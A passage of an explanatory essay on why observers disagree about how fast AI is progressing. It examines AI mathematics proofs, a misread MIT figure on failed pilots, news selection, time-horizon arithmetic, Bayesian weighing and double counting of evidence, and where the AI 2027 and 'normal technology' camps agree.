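But the proof's implications for other kinds of work are less clear. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything that can be tested, including making better AI. Understanding AI takes this possibility seriously but also considers the opposite one, that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof is consistent with both views, so the evidence to decide between them has to come from other tasks, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

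Even specialists in the same field disagree about what AI will prove next. P is the class of problems that computers can solve efficiently, and NP is the class whose solutions they can check efficiently. Most experts believe that the two differ, but nobody had proved this by early December. In a post on 25 November, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. This was a big change from September 2025, when he wrote that AI almost certainly couldn't yet write a whole research paper of good quality (quoted in Willison, 2025). Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, also believes that P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it. In a December post, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, he stood by his old prediction that he won't see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

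Aaronson had just seen a series of results on related problems. According to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had both published proofs that week for an algebraic relative of P versus NP, showing that VP differs from VNP. But solving a related problem does not necessarily help solve the main one. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* points out that neither these proofs nor the companies' faster algorithms for a central NP problem settle whether P equals NP.

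The disagreement is partly about whether the lack of a known approach still matters. Before November, it seemed a good reason to expect the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved too. In a March interview, Tao said mathematicians were fairly sure that proving it would require a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between fields. That counts somewhat against Fortnow. But Alpöge had a promising approach in a simpler setting, and outsiders don't know how often the companies have already tried P versus NP and failed. Such failures would support Fortnow's view, but companies have little reason to announce them.

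Younger mathematicians had begun to change their expectations even earlier. In Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff's October survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, about 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before OpenAI's October release, so they can't have been reacting to the Unique Games proof, let alone the Riemann one. Worried people may have been more likely to reply. The survey also measures expectations, and a student might leave the field because of a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

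A result in someone's own field can affect them more than a famous one elsewhere. One of OpenAI's ten August proofs concerned a problem that Henry Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), he wrote that this batch affected him in a way that earlier announcements hadn't. His reaction is understandable, but the month in which AI reaches a person's own speciality is weak evidence of how fast it is improving overall.

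At a Harvard meeting in October, 32 mathematicians recommended changing how departments hire and evaluate researchers and giving more support to students and early-career mathematicians (Harvard CMSA, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI*, 2026).

### Did 95% of company AI projects fail?

News of a failure can spread as widely as news of a success. In August 2025 news outlets reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The number came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) from MIT's NANDA project. They interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. None of these was a random sample of companies.

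The 95% also wasn't a failure rate for pilots. For AI tools built for a specific task, the report gave these figures:

| Stage | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Investigated such a tool | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 20% |
| Implemented one successfully | 5% |

If 20% ran a pilot and 5% succeeded, then a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. The 95% includes the organisations that never ran one, and even the 40% that had never looked into it. According to the same report, 40% of organisations had successfully implemented general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

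Its definition of success was both strict and vague. A task-specific tool counted only if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved each employee ten minutes a day might not count, because nobody would see the effect in the accounts, but an enthusiastic manager's opinion could be enough for a tool to qualify.

Better evidence since then supports a weaker claim. In the survey of about 6,000 firms covered earlier, most executives reported no effect on productivity. Most companies probably did have little to show for AI by the end of 2025, but that doesn't mean 95% of their projects had failed. Both studies also mostly predate the agents of 2026.

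### How cases become news

Journalists can cover only a few events out of thousands, and they tend to pick launches, records and disappointments. A month in which models improve at their usual rate isn't much of a story. Readers therefore tend to see breakthroughs alternate with disappointments, even if progress is steady.

Many users and commentators found GPT-5 underwhelming when OpenAI released it in August 2025. But Lee puts its time horizon at about three hours, compared with 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. That 4.5-fold increase in eight months means the time horizon doubled in less than four months, faster than METR's long-run trend of seven. OpenAI had released other models in between, so anyone who had kept up with them saw only the last step. The name also led people to expect a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A company that frequently releases small improvements will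 disappoint people more than one that releases them all at once after two years, even if both end up with the same model.

Companies also influence which cases become news and when. Mint reports that Alpöge found his proof late on 15 November and, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, asked its chief executive whether he could announce it. The proof came out later that week. This helps explain why readers hear about some results immediately and others much later, though the timing has no bearing on whether the proof is correct.

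The wording of a result can also make it seem more or less impressive. The headline on Howlett's article gave AI a "C–" for its score on First Proof, though it would have been just as accurate to report that an AI had solved at least six research problems in mathematics. The grade compares the system with a perfect student, while the alternative compares it with what AI could do a year earlier.

Journalists and their readers also judge AI by the versions they have used, so they can describe their own experience accurately and still be wrong about AI in general. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has pointed out that people who pay for the best models and use them for technical work see a very different system from people who use a chatbot casually. Someone who asks a free chatbot for a recipe now and then may notice hardly any change in a year, while a programmer sees agents go from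 finishing short functions to completing a day's work.

Heavy users see more of what the newest models can do, but they aren't neutral judges. They have often built their working habits around AI and, like the programmers in METR's first trial, can misjudge how much time it saves them. They also tend to work in fields where answers are easy to check, which is where models have improved most.

A journalist can look beyond their own experience with AI by talking to people who use it differently. A writer for Quanta Magazine began reporting on AI in mathematics in the autumn of 2025 and expected its effect to be limited, partly because chatbots had seemed unreliable in the writer's own limited use. The writer changed their mind after months of interviews.

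Good reporters also find failures that a score, such as a count of verified theorems, wouldn't show. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, considered some of OpenAI's manuscripts "AI slop", and an expert couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Scientific American's reporters, whose findings Infobae summarises, also asked OpenAI whether its model had posed some of the problems it solved. OpenAI didn't say, which makes the 9% success rate harder to interpret.

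## How can the same progress look fast and slow at once?

Someone who asks a free chatbot for recipes and a programmer who runs agents all day use different products, so it isn't surprising that they disagree about how fast AI is improving. But people could reach opposite conclusions even if they all studied the same system and it improved at a constant rate.

### An illustration with steady progress

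The numbers in this illustration are made up, though they are close to METR's findings. Suppose the best AI system starts with a 50% time horizon of one hour, and that the time horizon doubles every four months. It reaches 8 hours after a year and 64 hours after two. Suppose also that the system's chance of completing a task is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.4*n*))

where *n* is the number of doublings by which the time horizon exceeds the length of the task. If the task is longer than the time horizon, *n* is negative.

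| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 1 hour | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| 80% time horizon | 5 minutes | 43 minutes | 5.8 hours |
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 50% | 77% | 92% |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| Success on 64-hour tasks | 8% | 23% | 50% |

On one-hour tasks, the system's score rises by 27 percentage points in the first year and 15 in the second, so progress seems to be slowing down. On 64-hour tasks, the gains are 15 points and then 27, so it seems to be speeding up. On eight-hour tasks, the score rises by 27 points each year.

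If we count mistakes, progress looks faster in the second year, when the score seemed to stall. On one-hour tasks, the system fails at one task in two at the start, about one in four after a year and one in 12 after two years. The failure rate falls by a factor of 2.2 in the first year and 2.8 in the second.

A user who needs an 80% success rate will think a system is much less capable than a user who accepts 50% does. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% time horizon, for example, is about 11 times shorter than its 50% one. The 80% horizon grows just as fast across successive models, but with a gap that size it reaches any given length about three and a half doublings, or 14 months, later.

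Suppose a company won't hand its one-hour tasks to AI until AI gets 90% of them right. It would wait 22 months and could then hand over all of them at once. Anyone who judged AI by what this company did would see no change for nearly two years and then a sudden, large change, even though AI's progress in the 22nd month was not unusual.

A paper published at the end of the two years, using tests run 18 months earlier, reports a time horizon of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8 hours. The real one is by then 64 hours, about 23 times as long. If the delay is always 18 months, someone who reads only papers will still see the right growth rate. Growth looks slower only if the delay gets longer, as seems to have happened with papers on language models.

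All of these people have accurate data. Real disagreements have further causes, because AI doesn't improve at the same rate at everything.

### The main kinds of evidence

The table gives rough tendencies, and there are exceptions to all of them.

| Evidence | What it measures | Delay | Main bias | Verdict it tends to favour | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Capability on checkable tasks | Days to weeks | Cleaner than real work | Fast | AI researchers, forecasters |
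| Trials on real work | Quality of work or time saved | Months | Missing tasks and participants | Lower level, but rising | Employers, economists |
| Company records | AI's part in AI research | Weeks | Companies choose what to publish | Fast | Forecasters, safety researchers |
| Adoption and jobs data | Use of AI and its effects | Months to years | Question wording, other causes | Slow | Economists, governments |
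| Revenue | What customers pay | Weeks to months | Prices, rivals, chip shortages | Fast | Investors |
| Share prices | Expected profits | Almost none | Interest rates, politics | Varies with the market | Investors, journalists |
| Expert surveys | Beliefs about the future | Months to two years | Question wording, who replies | Slower than the outcome | Governments, academics |
| Published papers | Performance of older models | One to two years | Weak or outdated models | Slow | Academics, doctors |
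| Case studies | What one system did once | Days | Publicity for extremes | Fast or slow | Journalists |

Evidence that arrives quickly mostly suggests that AI progress is fast, while evidence that arrives late mostly suggests that it is slow. This is partly because late evidence describes older AI, and partly because AI's effects come after its capabilities. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *When AI Builds AI*, their report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They call benchmarks leading indicators of automated AI research, because a model must be able to do a task before anyone uses it for that task. Records of how AI companies use their own models are trailing indicators, though they have the advantage of describing real work.

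### When both sides expected the result

Suppose someone is unsure which of two views is right. On the fast view, AI will soon do most AI research and improve very quickly as a result. On the slow view, AI is a normal technology that will change the economy over decades. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence on the fast view / chance of the evidence on the slow view)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the evidence should hardly change anyone's mind, however impressive it is.

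Take the question of whether the leading AI companies' annualised revenue would pass $60 billion by the end of 2026. Superforecasters expected about $90 billion and Todd expected $225 billion, so both would have thought $60 billion likely. Suppose the fast view gave it a 95% chance and the slow view 80%. Revenue did pass $60 billion, so the likelihood ratio is

0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.19

Someone who started at even odds should now give the fast view a 54% chance. If revenue had fallen short, the ratio would have been 0.05 / 0.20, or 1 to 4, and the chance of the fast view would have dropped to 20%. In the Riemann example, by contrast, one proof changed even odds to 5 to 1, because the proof was much more likely under one view than under the other.

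Knowing the exact revenue adds little here to knowing that it passed $60 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI had annualised revenue of about $140 billion in late November. That is 1.56 times the superforecasters' figure, and Todd's figure is 1.61 times the actual revenue, so on a logarithmic scale the result is almost exactly halfway between the two forecasts. If we treat the forecasts as equally uncertain, the result gives almost no reason to favour either side.

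Toner and colleagues found that people who expected fast progress and people who expected slow progress both held assumptions that let them explain away unwelcome results. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic could call it a sign of limited general intelligence, while an optimist could blame the software around the model and expect rapid improvement once someone fixed it. When AI took over more research tasks, an optimist could expect this to speed up the automation of the rest. A sceptic could reply that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so rapid progress on them only meant reaching the next obstacle sooner.

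Such replies may be correct, but if a view makes both results fairly likely, neither result can strongly support it. A sceptic who counts models' failures at computer use as evidence for their view has to count successes as some evidence against it. It helps to write down the odds before the result comes in.

### Counting the same evidence twice

We can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that if we assume either view is true, learning one result does not change the probability of the others. Suppose three reports each favour the fast view by 3 to 1. If they are independent, the combined ratio is 27 to 1, and someone who began at even odds should give the fast view a 96% chance. If the second and third reports only repeat the first, the ratio is still 3 to 1 and the chance is 75%.

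The evidence from November 2026 is easy to count more than once. METR published its assessment of Anthropic, forecasters at the AI Futures Project used it to shorten their timelines five days later, and newspapers covered it. Someone who read all of these would have seen the same METR finding several times.

Sceptics can also count the same evidence twice. *When AI Builds AI* and the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* both cite METR's trial in which AI slowed programmers down. A reader who sees the slowdown in both has still learned about only one trial, which used AI tools from early 2025.

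Sources often overlap only in part. If the errors in *N* equally precise measurements have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is as accurate as the average of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. In Costa's audit, 52 of the 71 quantitative findings came from one version of METR's time horizon. He didn't estimate how strongly their errors were correlated, but if the figure were 0.5, the 52 measurements would be worth about two independent ones. Adding more of the same kind could never bring the total above two. Some shared errors, such as overestimating every task length by the same factor, don't affect the doubling time, though.

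The RAND review treats surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent methods, and argues that the signal is stronger because all three have moved towards earlier dates for artificial general intelligence. On the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, the median date moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But the people using these methods all saw ChatGPT come out and read much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. The review notes a similar problem with spending. The companies that invest the most in AI often predict the fastest progress, so their investments don't independently confirm their forecasts.

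One reasonable way to combine evidence is to group it by data source. For instance, everything that depends on METR's tasks goes in one group, and everything based on government jobs statistics goes in another. We can then judge how strongly each group as a whole favours one view, and multiply only across groups. This is rough because the groups aren't fully independent either, but it prevents a much-quoted result from being counted repeatedly.

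### Do people pick the evidence that suits them?

People may decide what they think of AI first and then cite whatever supports it, or they may form their views from the evidence they come across. An engineer at an AI company sees unreleased models every day, while an economist sees productivity statistics that have hardly moved, and both could be reasoning well from what they see. If differences in evidence were the whole explanation, people should mostly agree once they had shared what they knew.

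The Forecasting Research Institute tested something close to this in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

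In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said something other than the arguments had changed their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so a lack of understanding doesn't seem to explain the result.

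The two groups also expected similar things in the near term. By 2030, the answer to one of the best questions they found would close only about 5% of the gap between them. The groups differed little over progress in many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects, which people often argue about. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group.

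Much of the disagreement seemed to come from more general beliefs. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others to extinction, and was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The study was about the risk of catastrophe rather than the speed of progress. It may also exaggerate how stubborn forecasters are in general, because the Institute deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly.

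Continued disagreement also isn't proof of bias. Suppose both groups had learned something that was three times as likely to be true if AI was going to cause a catastrophe as if it wasn't. The sceptics' median should then have risen from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the worried group's from 25% to 50%. Both groups would have responded correctly to the same evidence, yet the gap between them would have doubled from about 25 percentage points to about 50.

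*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how quickly it would arrive. Most economists in the survey expected at least moderate AI progress but ordinary growth. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

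Economists' growth forecasts can differ because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is or about how much it would raise growth. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects 3% growth if it happens, while another gives it a 50% chance and expects 8%. Both expect 2% growth otherwise, so their overall forecasts are 2.3% and 5%. If the first economist adopted only the second's view of how likely rapid progress is, the first's forecast would rise to 2.5%. Adopting only the second's view of its effects would raise it to 3.8%. Agreeing on the likelihood of rapid progress would therefore leave most of the gap between their forecasts.

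*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces the public debate more to metaphors and "folk theories" about how technology changes society than to technical knowledge. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down public figures' arguments about AI risk into their premises and finds that most disagreements start from claims about cause and effect. The disagreement between OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio is a partial exception. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but disagree about whether new jobs will appear without government help, and also about what society owes the people who lose out.

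Researchers' views can also affect what evidence exists, because researchers choose what to test. In July 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two human-written papers and six days to answer each (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The agents did all the necessary engineering without help, but researchers who had written the original papers firmly rejected the results. The agents had settled on an approach too early, and when it failed they narrowed their claims instead of trying something new. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

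Some of the team, which includes Arvind Narayanan, are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon, and they warn that this view could have affected how the experiments were designed and interpreted. They blamed a lack of creativity and judgement for the results, while some of their co-authors blamed faulty reasoning. The team published the logs so that others could check. Of the 11 people it asked for predictions beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen. A sceptic can therefore use the same two experiments as an optimist, citing the rejected papers where the optimist cites the engineering.

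People see different evidence at work, and they start with different ideas about how quickly the world can change, which affect how much weight they give that evidence. On balance, the research gives little reason to think that deliberate cherry-picking is the main cause of their disagreement, but none of these studies can cleanly separate the other two influences. A better test would randomly assign people to see either benchmark results or jobs data, then compare their forecasts.

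### Common ground and where it ends

In July 2025, some of the people behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* spent two days at a CSET workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. That November, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which authors from both sides listed what they agreed on.

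Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the *AI 2027* team that AI would be at least as important as the internet. They also agreed that most existing benchmarks would probably saturate within a few years, so saturated benchmarks can't do much to settle their argument. Both sides thought that in 2029 AI might still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight. Even the *AI 2027* team regarded AI as a normal technology until it could do virtually everything top humans can, only faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if such a system came into use within ten years, their own view would have failed or stopped being useful.

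Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed with *AI 2027* about how much benchmark scores reveal about real work. *AI 2027* treated some benchmarks, including the HCAST tasks METR uses, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor thought a model could beat people on a coding benchmark without being able to replace software engineers, and they expected people to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an earlier reply to them by the *AI 2027* team at the AI Futures Project, called the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". The team expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that arguments about its present limits would no longer matter.

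Opponents can agree on a forecast and both be wrong. Both sides expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came less than a year after they made that forecast. If mathematics counts as science, and if the proof came from a single prompt as the company says, their forecast was wrong by more than two years.

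The two sides now disagree about something that will or won't happen fairly soon. In November 2026, *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the likely year for AI that could replace a company's entire research staff, barring a deliberate slowdown. Four months earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan's team had found that agents couldn't produce an acceptable research paper on their own, though Anthropic's restrictions had kept the team from testing the company's strongest model. If companies don't slow down, the state of AI research at the end of 2027 should be much better evidence about who is right than another saturated benchmark or another year of rising revenue. If they do slow down, the absence of such a system will be much weaker evidence against the forecast, which made an exception for that case.
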